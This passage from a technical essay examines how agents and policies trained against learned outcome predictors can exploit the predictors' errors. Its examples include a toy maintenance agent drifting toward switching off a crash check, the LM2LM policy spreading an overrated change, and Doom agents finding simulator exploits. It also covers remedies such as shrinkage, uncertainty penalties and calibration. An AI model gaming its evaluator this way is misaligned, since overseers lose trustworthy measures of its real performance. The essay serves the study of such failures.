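A fixed cut-off can also make noise look beneficial. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) proved that if the number of winners is fixed, scaling up the errors never improves the winners' average true value. With a fixed cut-off, larger errors can improve that average if the cut-off is lenient enough. For independent, normally distributed errors, this means a cut-off that more than about 80% of candidates would pass if there were no noise. The average improves because the noise excludes many mediocre candidates who deserved to pass, but the total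 loss from mistakes still grows.

Finally, shrinkage needs a correct prior. For an unpredictable action, the shrunk score is 80% prior and 20% estimate. If the evaluator believes that such actions average 0 when they average 0.5, it underrates each of them by 0.4. The same mistake about predictable actions would lower their scores by only 0.1. An unjustified belief that new approaches rarely work therefore has four times as much effect on the actions that are hardest to check.

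The evaluator must also know how noisy each estimate is. Shrinking every estimate by the same factor lowers expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the evaluator still favours unpredictable actions. If the evaluator cannot tell which estimates are noisier, a higher estimate may even mean a lower expected true value. In the example, an action with an estimate of 2 has an expected true value of 0.85, but one with an estimate of 3.5 has only 0.80, because it almost certainly belongs to the noisy group.

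These quantities are hard to measure because the spread of estimates reflects both real differences and errors, so people may resort to judgement. According to titotal, the charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies the reported benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment.

Hu and Tang had more success with repeated measurements. In their experiments, a model proposed four rewrites at a time and tested them on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the best-scoring rewrite's real advantage over its batch average was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. In one run, estimating the shrinkage factor from the test results alone reduced the average error in the winners' advantage from 5.0 percentage points to 0.6. The normal model overstated the reliability of the scores when a few rewrites were disastrous. The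 experiments support the curse and its remedy, but they provide no evidence for the fivefold or tenfold preference because the scores came from real trials and Hu and Tang did not compare predictable rewrites with unpredictable ones.

A learned outcome predictor's forecasts may already include some shrinkage, because training to minimise squared error pushes the model towards predicting the average result among cases it cannot distinguish. This is a reason to expect its forecasts to favour predictable actions even without an explicit adjustment. But training enforces this only for the kinds of action in the data. If the log contains only three rewrites, the forecast for a fourth depends mostly on how the model happens to generalise, and it could behave like a raw estimate or a shrunk one.

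### Variable results with a known average

Noise in this argument means error in the estimate of an action's average value. Variation in the action's outcomes doesn't matter if the average is known. For example, a bet that wins or loses 10 on a fair coin has an average value of exactly 0, so the estimate has no error and doesn't need to be shrunk.

With the invented probabilities used before, the maintenance agent's patches have a true average value of 0.61 and its rewrites 0.72. Suppose the average values of different kinds of repair have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. After 400 logged patches, the error in their measured average is tiny and their shrinkage factor is 0.99. After three logged rewrites, the factor is only 0.16. If those rewrites averaged exactly 0.72, shrinkage would reduce their estimate to 0.54, and the agent would choose a patch, estimated at 0.61. Even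 three perfect results would give rewrites an estimate of only 0.58.

With 400 rewrites in the log, the factor would be 0.96 and the rewrite would have the highest estimate, 0.71, even though its results would vary as much as before.

### Is the calibrated preference a bias?

With only three rewrites as evidence, the evaluator picks the worse repair. Whether this counts as bias depends on what we hold fixed. If two actions from the earlier calculation both have a true value of 1.5, the shrunk estimate will average 1.2 for a predictable action and 0.3 for an unpredictable one. When we hold true value fixed in this way, shrinkage is heavily biased against excellent unpredictable actions.

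Among actions with a shrunk estimate of 1, the true values average 1 for both predictable and unpredictable actions, so the evaluator underrates neither kind. Smith and Winkler argue for this second test, which compares actions with the same estimate, because a chooser knows the estimates and not the true values. Raw estimates fail the test, since an unpredictable action with a raw estimate of 3 is worth only 0.6 on average.

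Aigner and Cain had the same difficulty in defining discrimination. They did not count a pay gap as economic discrimination if each group's average pay matched its average productivity. But they did call the result discriminatory when unprejudiced employers hired only the highest-rated applicants. Part of the objection is that a capable applicant loses a job because of a bad test. A software rewrite is not owed fair treatment, so for actions the question is whether the preference leads to worse results.

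For a single, final choice, if the prior is correct, no other rule that uses the same information has a higher expected value than picking the highest shrunken estimate. This rule can favour predictable actions without any aversion to risk. Shrinkage only corrects the prediction, whereas Aigner and Cain's risk-averse employer deducts a further amount for uncertainty, even between applicants with the same predicted skill. Calling shrinkage a "bias" is misleading because it improves the expected result.

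If the agent will face similar choices again, giving rewrites a low score also keeps it from collecting more data about them. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) makes the related point that reserving college places for students whose records are less informative changes who gets in, but the college still cannot identify the best of them as reliably as it can with other students. An agent can often do better than the college by running a trial, but shrinkage does not count the value of what the agent would learn. If a developer applies the single-choice rule to every decision in a long series, the preference for predictable actions can become a bias in the ordinary sense, because it persists when a few experiments would have corrected it.

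Hu and Tang's results suggest that the best rule for one decision may not be the best for many. They compared a calibrated rule, which accepted a rewrite only if its shrunk gain was positive, with a rule that accepted any rewrite that scored better than the current instructions. Over complete runs, the calibrated rule did not produce better final instructions.

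## Training a policy against a predictor that makes mistakes

In the calculations so far, the agent chose from a fixed list of actions. Training changes that list, so one overrated action can spread throughout the policy's behaviour. This is the best argument that scoring actions by their predicted outcomes favours actions whose outcomes the predictor gets wrong, rather than actions that are easy to predict.

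### How a rare mistake takes over

Suppose the maintenance agent has a third option, switching off the check that triggers most of the crashes. This stops the crashes but lets wrong invoices go out, so its true value is 0.20. The log contains no example of it, and the predictor scores it at 0.90. The predictor scores patches and rewrites correctly, at 0.61 and 0.72. At first the policy proposes a patch 90% of the time, a rewrite 9% and switching off the check 1%.

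If the agent only picks the best of four proposals, the bad option is among them about 4% of the time, and that rate never rises. Now suppose the developer trains the policy on the scores. A simple learning rule multiplies each action's probability by e^(0.1 × score) at every update, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

| Updates | Patch | Rewrite | Check switched off | Average predicted score | Average true value |
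|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 67% | 20% | 13% | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 18% | 16% | 66% | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 300 | 1% | 4% | 95% | 0.89 | 0.23 |

A developer who watches only the predicted scores sees steady improvement. The predictor's error on the third option stays at 0.70 throughout training, but the policy chooses that option more and more often.

Large errors of this kind tend to occur where data are sparse, because plentiful data would usually have corrected them. The predictor may underrate just as many unfamiliar actions, but the policy soon stops proposing those. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that ordinary trial and error would correct an overrated action's rating, since the agent would try the action and receive a poor reward. A policy trained only on predictions never gets that correction.

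Only consistent errors have this effect. Timor (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, proved for a standard learning algorithm that random reward errors with an average of zero leave the average update correct. They only make individual updates noisier, and more trials reduce that noise. The optimizer's curse can arise from a single unlucky draw, but a long training run averages out such draws, leaving only the mistakes that the predictor repeats every time it evaluates the same action.

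### From simulated monsters to a general proof

Researchers encountered this problem in simulators long before they used language models as predictors. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of the video game *Doom*. In some runs, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, but these did not work in the real game. In the same year, Thanard Kurutach and colleagues trained policies against an ensemble of models, so that a policy would gain less reward by exploiting a mistake in one model.

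*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that some opportunity for exploitation nearly always exists. It defines a model as exploitable if one policy has a higher predicted value than another but a lower true value. Suppose a set of policies allows small adjustments to the action probabilities in every direction, and neither the predicted value nor the true value is the same for all of them. Then the model is either exploitable or ranks every pair correctly. The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change raises the predicted value and lowers the true one, the policies before and after it are a misranked pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, the predicted and true rankings are identical. Considering only policies that are close to the best does not avoid the problem.

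The misranking may be tiny, however. Let H be the effective number of steps ahead that count, 1/(1 − γ), with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any set of next states. Rearranging the paper's bound gives the largest margin by which the model and reality can both separate two policies in opposite directions:

largest margin = δH(H − 1) / (1 + δ(H − 1))

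With an error of one percentage point (δ = 0.01) and 10 steps, the margin is at most 0.83 out of a possible return of 10. With 100 steps it can reach 50 out of 100.

This supports the existing remedy of using shorter forecasts. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a 2019 method by Michael Janner and colleagues that starts many short forecasts from real states, instead of a few long ones. *WoVR* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that learn in a video-like world model, where long forecasts can drift into "hallucinated success" and reward the robot for a task it would have failed in reality. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual returns stayed close on a simulated balancing task, so exploitation is not inevitable. They probably stayed close because the method looked only a few steps ahead and made a new plan at every step.

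The theorem does not prove that training will find the misranked policies, or that those policies involve unfamiliar actions. A model that overrates routine patches is also exploitable. Experiments are needed to test whether training moves policies toward poorly predicted actions.

### When predicted gains are the reward

In LM2LM, the most detailed experiment with language models, Lin and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion parameters to propose changes to the training of other language models. A second, frozen language model predicted the gain from each proposal, using records of real experiments. The reward was the predicted gain, adjusted for the typical spread of gains on that task and capped so that a few extreme predictions could not dominate.

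Lin and colleagues started the predictor with 100 real records. In one version of the system, they never added more. In the full version, they paused training after steps 16, 40 and 64, carried out some of the proposals with the highest predicted gains, and added the real results to the predictor's prompt. They call this on-policy calibration. For a closer analysis, they extended training in both versions from 96 to 128 steps and added a fourth calibration to the full version. They also carried out the policy's proposals in 60 test situations that it had not been trained on, to compare predicted gains with real ones.

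The learning algorithm uses comparisons within a group of proposals for the same situation. A proposal's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and training makes proposals with a positive advantage more probable. The predictor therefore needs to get the advantages right, even if its forecasts are too high overall. Lin and colleagues measured the agreement between predicted and real advantages on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (exactly proportional):

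| Measure | Fixed records, step 16 | Fixed records, step 128 | Updated records, steps 16 to 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between predicted and real advantages | 0.69 | −0.42 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| Pairs of proposals ranked correctly | 72% | 37% | 61% to 69% |
| Encouraged proposals that were really below average | 18% | 55% | 30% to 36% |

Random guessing would rank about half of the pairs of new proposals correctly. The predictor ranked only 37% correctly, so the proposal with the higher predicted gain was usually the worse one. Unfamiliar proposals alone would not push the rate below half, but selecting for high predicted gain would, if the policy had learned to make proposals that scored well because of the predictor's mistakes.

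The two versions produced different policies, so one policy's proposals might have been harder to judge. To rule this out, Lin and colleagues used both sets of records to score the proposals of the policy trained with updated records. At step 128, the original records ranked 44% of the pairs correctly and the updated ones 61%.

One change to NanoChat, a family of small models, illustrates the whole process. It altered the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a model processes between updates, and the original records contained no example of it. The predictor gave it a reward of 0.7 to 1.25, but its real reward averaged about −1.46. Early in training, about 30% of the policy's NanoChat proposals included the change. With fixed records, that share rose to 79% by step 64. In the full version, the first calibration tested seven such proposals, and five made the model worse. The predictor then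 gave the change a reward of −1.66, and its share fell to 8% by step 64. NanoChat supplied 17 of the 60 test situations, so this one mistake may account for a good part of the reversed rankings in the table.

An idea's share of proposals can rise without the policy exploiting the predictor. For the OLMo-3 family, the policy also came to favour a different optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters. The share of proposals using it rose from 7% to 78%, and in the test situations, 93% of the proposals that used it improved the model. Training on the predictor's scores had spread a bad idea for NanoChat, and the same process spread a good one here because the predictor was right.

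### Choosing which predictions to check

Lin and colleagues found that calibration worked better when it tested the proposals the predictor rated highest than when it tested a random sample of the policy's current proposals. Each method used 200 real experiments in total. They measured gains in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The average gain on test situations was 17.06 when calibration used the top-rated proposals and 10.84 when it used the random sample. Before training, the policy's proposals made models worse by 7.94 on average.

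Random calibration was slow to correct the NanoChat mistake. Its first batch included no proposal with the overrated change, so the predictor kept rewarding the change until the second batch, after step 40. The policy took time to respond to the correction, and the change's share of NanoChat proposals peaked at 80% at step 48. Random calibration also created a new mistake. One proposal in its first batch replaced part of the attention mechanism in an OLMo model and happened to reduce that model's error by 1.43%. After receiving this result, the predictor began to reward the replacement on other OLMo tasks. By step 96, it appeared in 53% of the policy's proposals for OLMo test situations, where it usually did harm.

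So real data can introduce errors into a predictor's forecasts as well as correct them. Wang and colleagues found a similar case with a simple statistical method that predicts a change's effect from the past experiments most like it. The method predicted that an optimizer change would help NanoChat, because similar changes had helped other models. But NanoChat already used that type of optimizer, and the change made it worse. Lin and colleagues' random calibration did worse than a version with 200 fixed records, which achieved an average gain of 14.76. That gain also shows that a policy can exploit some of a predictor's errors and still learn a good deal from its other forecasts.

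Top-rated calibration runs real experiments on the proposals the predictor rates highest, which are the kind the policy is learning to make. It doesn't help good proposals that the predictor underrates, because they never reach the top of the list and so are never tested.

LM2LM's reward also included a diversity bonus for the less common kinds of change within each group of eight proposals. This complicates any conclusion about familiar and unfamiliar actions. The bonus appears to have been the same in all the versions, so it should not explain the differences between them. But if the policy moved away from common proposals in general, the bonus could be part of the reason. It is a poor explanation for the NanoChat case, where the same change appears in 79% of proposals and the predictor's mistake was evidently large enough to outweigh the bonus.

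### Cases where predicted rewards worked

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, trained agents that write machine-learning programs and found no such collapse. A frozen copy of the agent's original model predicted how well each program would do. On unseen competitions, a model with 4 billion parameters started at an average leaderboard percentile of 7.3. Training on predicted scores alone raised this to 12.9. Training on real scores raised it to 15.2 but took more than three times as much computation.

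Their analysis divides a predicted score into three parts:

predicted score = real score + b + ξ

where b is the consistent error for that program and ξ is random noise. They proved an upper limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best possible score. Part of the limit shrinks as training continues, and a smaller step size reduces the part that comes from noise. A third part grows with the square of the largest consistent error, and neither longer training nor smaller steps remove it. This is a worst-case guarantee, so it is compatible with both the good result here and the collapse with LM2LM's fixed records.

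Yang and colleagues then also ran the programs in about 10% of the groups to get real scores. They used these scores to correct the predictions, and gave them more weight when the predictions were unreliable. This raised the percentile to 16.4, above the result from real scores alone. Their correction maps each predicted score to a typical real score and never maps a higher prediction to a lower score, so it can shrink the gap between an overrated program and a better one but cannot reverse their order. LM2LM's method can reverse the order because its predictor is given the results of particular kinds of change.

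Using the predictor only for selection limits the damage further. MLE-World, a system built by Ko and colleagues, uses predictions to help an agent decide which program to run, but not to train the agent. If a program's predicted score would be a new record, the agent always runs it, however confident the predictor is, so an overrated program wastes one run. With this safeguard, favouring uncertain predictions can even help. In one test, adding points for uncertainty raised the average leaderboard percentile from 38.6 to 45.4. The advantage was less clear in the main comparison, where a rule with a smaller bonus scored 52.1 and the rule without one scored 50.2, a difference within the margin of error.

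### Plans that succeed only in the forecast

A predictor can be too optimistic before any training. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested language models as predictors for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. The games started from 500 different positions, and a fixed program that imitates human players chose the orders for one player, the agent. The agent succeeded if it held at least as much territory after ten phases as at the start.

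When the agent played in the real game engine, it succeeded 65% of the time. Ni and colleagues then replaced the engine with a small language model they had trained on past games. The model saw the agent's orders but not the other players', and predicted each new board. The agent appeared to succeed 83% of the time, but when Ni and colleagues replayed the same orders in the engine, only 41% of the plans worked. When the language model also saw the other players' orders, the agent succeeded 56% of the time in the forecast and 51% in the replay, so most of the overestimate came from not knowing what the opponents would do.

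The fall from 83% to 41% overstates the predictor's error, because the replayed orders could not adapt when the game went differently. The difference between 83% and 65% is a fairer measure of the optimism. The optimism is also not model exploitation, because the program that chose the orders had not learned from the forecasts or picked plans that looked good in them.

In another experiment, the agent considered several sets of orders at each movement phase and chose the one with the best predicted board. Unless the language model was given the opponents' orders, considering more sets raised the predicted gain but not the real gain, because the agent increasingly chose orders that the predictor overrated.

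The opponents always played the move that their own program rated highest, so these games had no outcome noise. A predictor that had learned the opponents' program perfectly would have made no mistakes. The agent chose overrated actions because the predictor had learned that program imperfectly, not because the game was random.

Training on imagined games did less harm than these results might suggest. Ni and colleagues trained new policies to imitate the agent's orders in successful games. A policy trained on 2,000 real games succeeded in 54% of its tests, compared with 47.5% for one trained on 2,000 imagined games and 53.5% for one trained on 1,000 of each. However, each policy learned from a fixed set of games, so it could not search for the predictor's mistakes over many rounds as LM2LM's policy did.

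### A reward with no term for accuracy

All these training methods reward the policy for a high predicted score, whether or not the prediction is accurate. Suppose one action is worth 0.7 and the predictor scores it correctly. Another is worth 0.2, but the predictor overrates it by 0.5. Both get a score of 0.7, so training encourages them equally. If the predictor instead underrates an action by 0.5, training discourages it, although the error is the same size.

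Model exploitation therefore favours actions whose value the predictor greatly overestimates, rather than unpredictable actions in general. Training does not draw the policy towards random outcomes if the predictor gets their average value right, or towards actions with little data if their forecast value is low. When the predictor is right about a high-value action, as it was about the OLMo-3 optimizer, the same training makes the policy choose well-predicted actions more often.

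LM2LM still gives some evidence that the policy drifted away from proposals the original predictor could judge. Even when the policy learned from updated records, a predictor using the original records ended up ranking its proposals less accurately than chance, although the diversity bonus may have contributed. Lin and colleagues did not compare this with a policy trained on real results, which might also have moved beyond the original records in search of better ideas.

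Meanwhile, the policy's own behaviour can become easier to predict. By step 64 of training with fixed records, about four in five NanoChat proposals changed the number of tokens per update, and the predictor was still forecasting that this change would help.

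## Penalties for uncertainty

In LM2LM, Lin and colleagues corrected the predictor by carrying out some of the policy's proposals. A developer who has only a fixed record cannot do that. The usual remedy is to lower an action's score when the predictor is uncertain about it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general formula:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here r is the predicted reward, u measures the predictor's uncertainty, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The developer trains the policy on r̃ instead of r and can leave the rest of the training unchanged.

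Trained this way, the policy can raise its score by finding actions with better results or actions whose predicted outcomes are less uncertain. Some methods tie the penalty directly to familiarity by subtracting an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the record contains that action in that situation. With 400 patches and three rewrites in the maintenance agent's log, the penalty for a rewrite is 11.5 times the penalty for a patch.

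### The size of the penalty

Suppose, as before, that the predictor badly overrates switching off the check that triggers most of the crashes, but that it also reports some uncertainty. The numbers are again invented:

| Action | True value | Estimate | Uncertainty | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 0.75 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.605 | 0.603 | 0.600 |
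| Rewrite | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.645 | 0.608 | 0.570 |
| Check switched off | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.500 |

With a weak penalty, the agent still switches off the check. A strong penalty prevents that, but it also makes the rewrite score lower than the patch. The agent chooses the best action only if λ is between 0.72 and 0.79, and a developer who doesn't know the true values would struggle to find that range.

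If an action's true value is very probably within λu of its estimate, the penalised score is a lower confidence bound, meaning that the true value is very probably at least that high. The lower-confidence-bound rule is to pick the action with the highest such score.

A gambling machine with two arms shows how quickly this rule can settle on the familiar option. Each arm pays 1 or nothing. The predictor expects the familiar arm to pay 0.5 on average, with an uncertainty of 0.025, which is about what 400 recorded pulls would leave. It expects the untried arm to pay 0.6, with an uncertainty of 0.25. The familiar arm wins if

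0.5 − 0.025λ > 0.6 − 0.25λ

which means that λ is greater than 0.1/0.225, or about 0.44. At λ = 1, the scores are 0.475 and 0.35, and the untried arm would need an estimate above 0.725 to win. At λ = 2, it would need one above 0.95. Once λ exceeds about 2.2, the untried arm loses even if the predictor expects it to pay every time.

The randomness of the familiar arm costs it almost nothing, because u here measures only uncertainty about the average.

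### What the rule guarantees

Suppose that every action's true value lies within b(a) of its estimate, and that the agent picks the action with the highest value of estimate − b(a). Call the truly best action a* and the chosen action â. Then

true value of â ≥ estimate of â − b(â) ≥ estimate of a* − b(a*) ≥ true value of a* − 2b(a*)

The first and last steps follow from the limit on the errors. The middle step holds because â scores at least as high as a* under the rule. The agent therefore loses at most 2b(a*), twice the uncertainty about the best action.

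This limit does not depend on uncertainty about the other actions. If the agent took the action with the highest estimate, the limit would be b(a*) + b(â), and â could be the least understood action on the list. The penalty therefore works against model exploitation, because adding a thousand poorly understood bad actions does not weaken the guarantee as long as the error limits hold.

But the guarantee is only useful if the data cover the best action well. In the gambling example, let b be twice the uncertainty. The guarantee then limits the agent's loss per pull to 0.1 if the familiar arm is best, but only to 1 if the untried arm is best. Since no arm can pay more than 1, the second limit would hold whatever the agent did.

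Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proved a similar result for policies that act over many steps. The policy with the highest penalised return falls short of the best policy by at most 2λ times the total uncertainty the best policy would encounter, with later steps counting for less. The proof assumes that u is at least as large as the predictor's error everywhere. It also requires a large λ, because a mistake at one step can affect everything that follows. If rewards range up to 1 and γ is 0.99, the simplest version of the theory sets λ at 99, so an error estimate of 0.01 would cancel almost all of the reward available at any single step. In practice, Yu and colleagues choose λ by experiment and estimate u with a method that doesn't guarantee it will be as large as the error, so the proof does not cover the working algorithm.

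Jiang and Xie distinguish data that cover every policy the developer might consider from data that cover a single good one. Pessimism needs only the second kind, but the existing data may not cover even one good policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys results in which the amount of data needed grows with a coefficient that measures how poorly the existing data cover the target policy. When the coefficient is infinite, no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions.

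Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, proved that the worst-case loss comes from the gap in the record, not the penalty. They constructed problems in which the best policy sometimes takes actions missing from the record. Any policy learned from that record alone loses nearly as much as the upper limit they proved for their own pessimistic method's loss. The penalty does affect which mistake the agent makes. A strong penalty consistently keeps the agent to what the record covers, while an agent without one might gamble, with good or bad results.

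A moderate penalty still leaves room for new behaviour if the predictor generalises well. Yu and colleagues used recordings of a simulated two-legged "cheetah" that had learned to run to train policies for a new task, jumping as high as possible while running. The best recorded run scored 1,809 on the new task. A policy trained on the predictor without a penalty scored 2,971, and one trained with the penalty scored 4,017. In a second task, a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run straight ahead had to run at an angle. The best recording scored 2,312, the unpenalised policy 14 and the penalised policy 2,531. The penalty helped the agent outperform the recordings, presumably because it kept the policy away from inaccurate forecasts while still letting it use accurate ones.

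### Noise counted as ignorance

Both methods use an ensemble of predictors, but they penalise different things. In MOReL, Kidambi and colleagues measure the largest difference between any two predictors' average forecasts. If it exceeds a threshold, the simulated run moves permanently to a "HALT" state with a large negative reward. In MOPO, each predictor forecasts a distribution, and u is the largest spread that any of them predicts. The penalty grows gradually with u, so a policy can cross an uncertain region briefly if the reward on the other side is large enough.

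*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as typically the kind that comes from limited data, measured by disagreement within the ensemble. But Yu and colleagues designed their measure to capture outcome noise as well. The two earlier pairs of crash forecasts, which have the same total variance but for different reasons, show how much the choice of measure matters:

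| Two equally credible forecasts | Difference in means (MOReL) | Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | Standard deviation of the whole ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of 2 and 8 crashes, each with variance 1 | 6 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Both means 5 crashes, each with variance 10 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

MOReL's measure is large when the predictors disagree and zero when they agree that the result is random. MOPO's measure is larger in the second case than in the first. The standard deviation of the whole ensemble, which Lu and colleagues recommend, treats the two cases alike. Both MOPO's measure and the ensemble's standard deviation therefore penalise gambles even when the odds are well understood.

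This difference hardly showed in Lu and colleagues' tests on simulated robots. On the same two robots as before, the rank correlation with the predictor's actual error was 0.78 and 0.71 for MOPO's measure and 0.79 and 0.77 for MOReL's, slightly below the figures for the ensemble's standard deviation. But these simulators are deterministic, so there was no outcome noise to penalise by mistake, and any predicted spread could only reflect what the predictor had failed to learn. The tests are good evidence that all three measures detect prediction errors in these simulators, but they provide no evidence about environments with real randomness.

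Lu and colleagues also tested the measures on policies like those the penalty is supposed to restrain. They trained policies without a penalty, picked the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their real ones, and replayed those policies' simulated movements in the true simulator. For one robot, the ensemble's standard deviation tracked the error as well as before. For the other, its correlation with the error fell from 0.82 to 0.61, and the correlations for MOPO's and MOReL's measures fell to 0.58. A penalty can therefore become less reliable when a policy exploits the model. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) reviews evidence that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make penalised policies perform and generalise worse.

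Some later methods restrict the penalty to model uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses such a penalty to train policies for real robots from recorded data. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduced the method in simulation with different penalty weights (λ), including no penalty. With a stronger penalty, the policy kept to states where the predictor was less uncertain. Its forecast reward fell, and so did the gap between forecast and actual reward.

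Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, takes the opposite approach and penalises noise alone. Özalp argues that an agent that can run new trials should visit the situations it knows little about. The algorithm learns how much an action's value varies because of randomness in the next step, then subtracts β times the standard deviation. (Part of that variation comes from the policy's own changes during training.)

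The effect appears in a toy task where a point has to cross a square to a target in one corner, with a circular danger zone in the middle. Each step at the centre of the zone has a 10% chance of losing 10 points, with the risk falling to about 0.2% at the edge. A step at the centre therefore loses 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 3. With β = 0.5, the highest value in Özalp's main experiments, the agent would treat that step as a loss of roughly 2.5 points. The straight path through the zone has the best average score, but agents with higher β went around the zone more often. Özalp trained only one agent for each setting, so the results illustrate the detour but don't measure how large or reliable it is.

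More data would not remove this detour, because a penalty on noise remains even if the agent knows the odds exactly. A penalty on model uncertainty shrinks as the agent collects data, so an agent that logged 400 more rewrites would lose most of its reluctance to rewrite.

The penalty's effect on performance varied widely in Özalp's other tasks. Raising β from 0 to 0.5 improved a simulated hopping robot's score from 1,132 to 3,364, apparently because the penalty corrected estimates that were too high. In a lunar-landing task with wind and turbulence, the same change lowered the score from 266 to −78.

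### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

If a strong penalty makes familiarity part of the goal, an agent might behave sensibly even when the rest of its goal is wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with recordings of a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward as fast as possible without falling. They kept the recorded movements but replaced the rewards to make three versions of the data: one with all zeros, one with random numbers between 0 and 1, and one with the negatives of the true rewards, so that successful hopping counted as failure.

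Policies trained on these rewards often performed much better than the policies that produced the recordings, and better than policies trained to imitate them. In some cases they beat policies trained on the true reward. They kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the false rewards favoured staying upright. Li and colleagues found similar effects with several algorithms on dozens of datasets, including tasks for robot arms.

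Their explanation is that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm solves a constrained problem without anyone having stated the constraint:

maximise the reward in the data, on condition that the policy stays within the data support

The condition applies to the whole future course of events. A pessimistic agent avoids even an action that is common in the record if it leads to a situation the record doesn't cover, whereas an agent that imitates the record does not look ahead in this way. Li and colleagues call the pessimistic agent's tendency to stay within the record a "survival instinct". If the reward is zero everywhere, the only goal left is to meet the condition. If the reward is negated, the policy follows the best-scoring course of action that stays within the record, so the robot hops if all such courses involve competent hopping.

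In a small grid world, an agent has to reach a key and avoid lava. Li and colleagues ended a recording early when the agent touched the lava, but a run that reached the key could stay there indefinitely, so the longest recordings were the successful ones. Their algorithm used a penalty proportional to 1/√n and treated any run that ended early as having the lowest possible return. It learned the same policy with all three false rewards, and that policy reached the key. An agent that imitated the recordings failed. The information about the goal came from how Li and colleagues collected the data, since the rewards either contained none or were misleading.

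Li and colleagues conclude that pessimistic learning is "doubly robust". It can succeed if the rewards are correct and the record covers a good policy. It can also succeed with incorrect rewards if nearly every policy that stays within the record is good. They expect this second condition to hold in fields such as healthcare and robotics, where only qualified people or systems produce the data, or where someone intervenes before a serious failure.

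The algorithms that Li and colleagues name in their experiments learn from the record without an outcome predictor, so the experiments are limited evidence about model-based evaluation. Their proof covers MOPO and MOReL, but only if the pessimism is strong enough and certain technical conditions hold. In practice, how closely the agent keeps to the record under those methods depends on the chosen λ or threshold and on how well the ensemble detects unfamiliar situations.

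### When the record is a poor guide

The same mechanism can preserve bad habits. Suppose the engineers who applied the 400 patches never backed up the billing data first, and were lucky each time. Making a backup is prudent and takes little effort, and the reward might even favour it slightly. But the log contains no example of a backup followed by a patch, so the predictor is uncertain about the combination, and a strong penalty for uncertainty rules it out. The agent therefore learns to patch without a backup.

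Li and colleagues warn that if the bias in the data conflicts with what the user wants, even the correct reward will not produce the right behaviour. A developer who looks only at the reward function would miss the problem, because the agent's effective goal also depends on the choice of data.

Kidambi and colleagues measured how much the quality of the recordings matters. For each of four simulated robots, they trained MOReL on two sets of recordings of the same size, one from a partly trained policy and the other from a policy that moved at random. Depending on the robot, the policy learned from the random recordings achieved between 27% and 65% of the return of the policy learned from the better recordings. MOReL still learned useful movements from the random recordings.

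Collecting more varied data is a partial solution. It can bring a better policy within the agent's reach, but Li and colleagues point out that it also loosens the constraint. The agent then has more ways to pursue a mistaken reward. If the data includes many kinds of repair, including reckless ones, the agent's caution no longer compensates for an error in the reward. Narrow data protects against a bad reward only to the extent that the people who produced it behaved well.

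### Averaging over models and learning during use

Ni and colleagues, whose gambling problem with one untried option appeared earlier, dispute the need for a penalty. Their alternative, NEUBAY, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, starts from the same ensemble. A conservative method looks for a policy that does well under the worst model that fits the data, or close to it. NEUBAY looks for the policy with the best average return across the models:

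conservative: maximise the lowest J(π, m) among plausible models m

Bayesian: maximise the average J(π, m) over plausible models m

The policy also has a memory. Because each simulated run uses one model from start to finish, the policy can learn to identify the model from early results and adjust its behaviour. It adapts to early results in the same way in the real environment. Kidambi and colleagues' limit on what can be learned from a fixed record applies to policies that respond only to the current situation, so it does not rule out this kind of adaptation.

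The two-armed machine shows why trying an uncertain option can be worth a good deal. Suppose the untried arm is equally likely to pay 0.35 or 0.85 on average, which gives the same mean of 0.6 and uncertainty of 0.25 as before. Over 100 pulls, an agent with a strong penalty always uses the familiar arm and collects 50 on average, while an agent that always uses the untried arm collects 60. A third agent pulls the untried arm ten times, keeps using it if it pays at least six times, and otherwise returns to the familiar arm, collecting about 66. Compared with the first agent, it loses about 3 if the untried arm is bad and gains about 35 if it is good.

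Ni and colleagues' own experiment had the same structure, and each test also lasted 100 pulls. With a large enough penalty, the agent always chose the familiar arm, however good the new arm was. Without a penalty, the agent tried the new arm and then settled on the better of the two. It did slightly worse than the penalised agent when the new arm was bad, because it had used some pulls to test that arm, and clearly better when the new arm was good.

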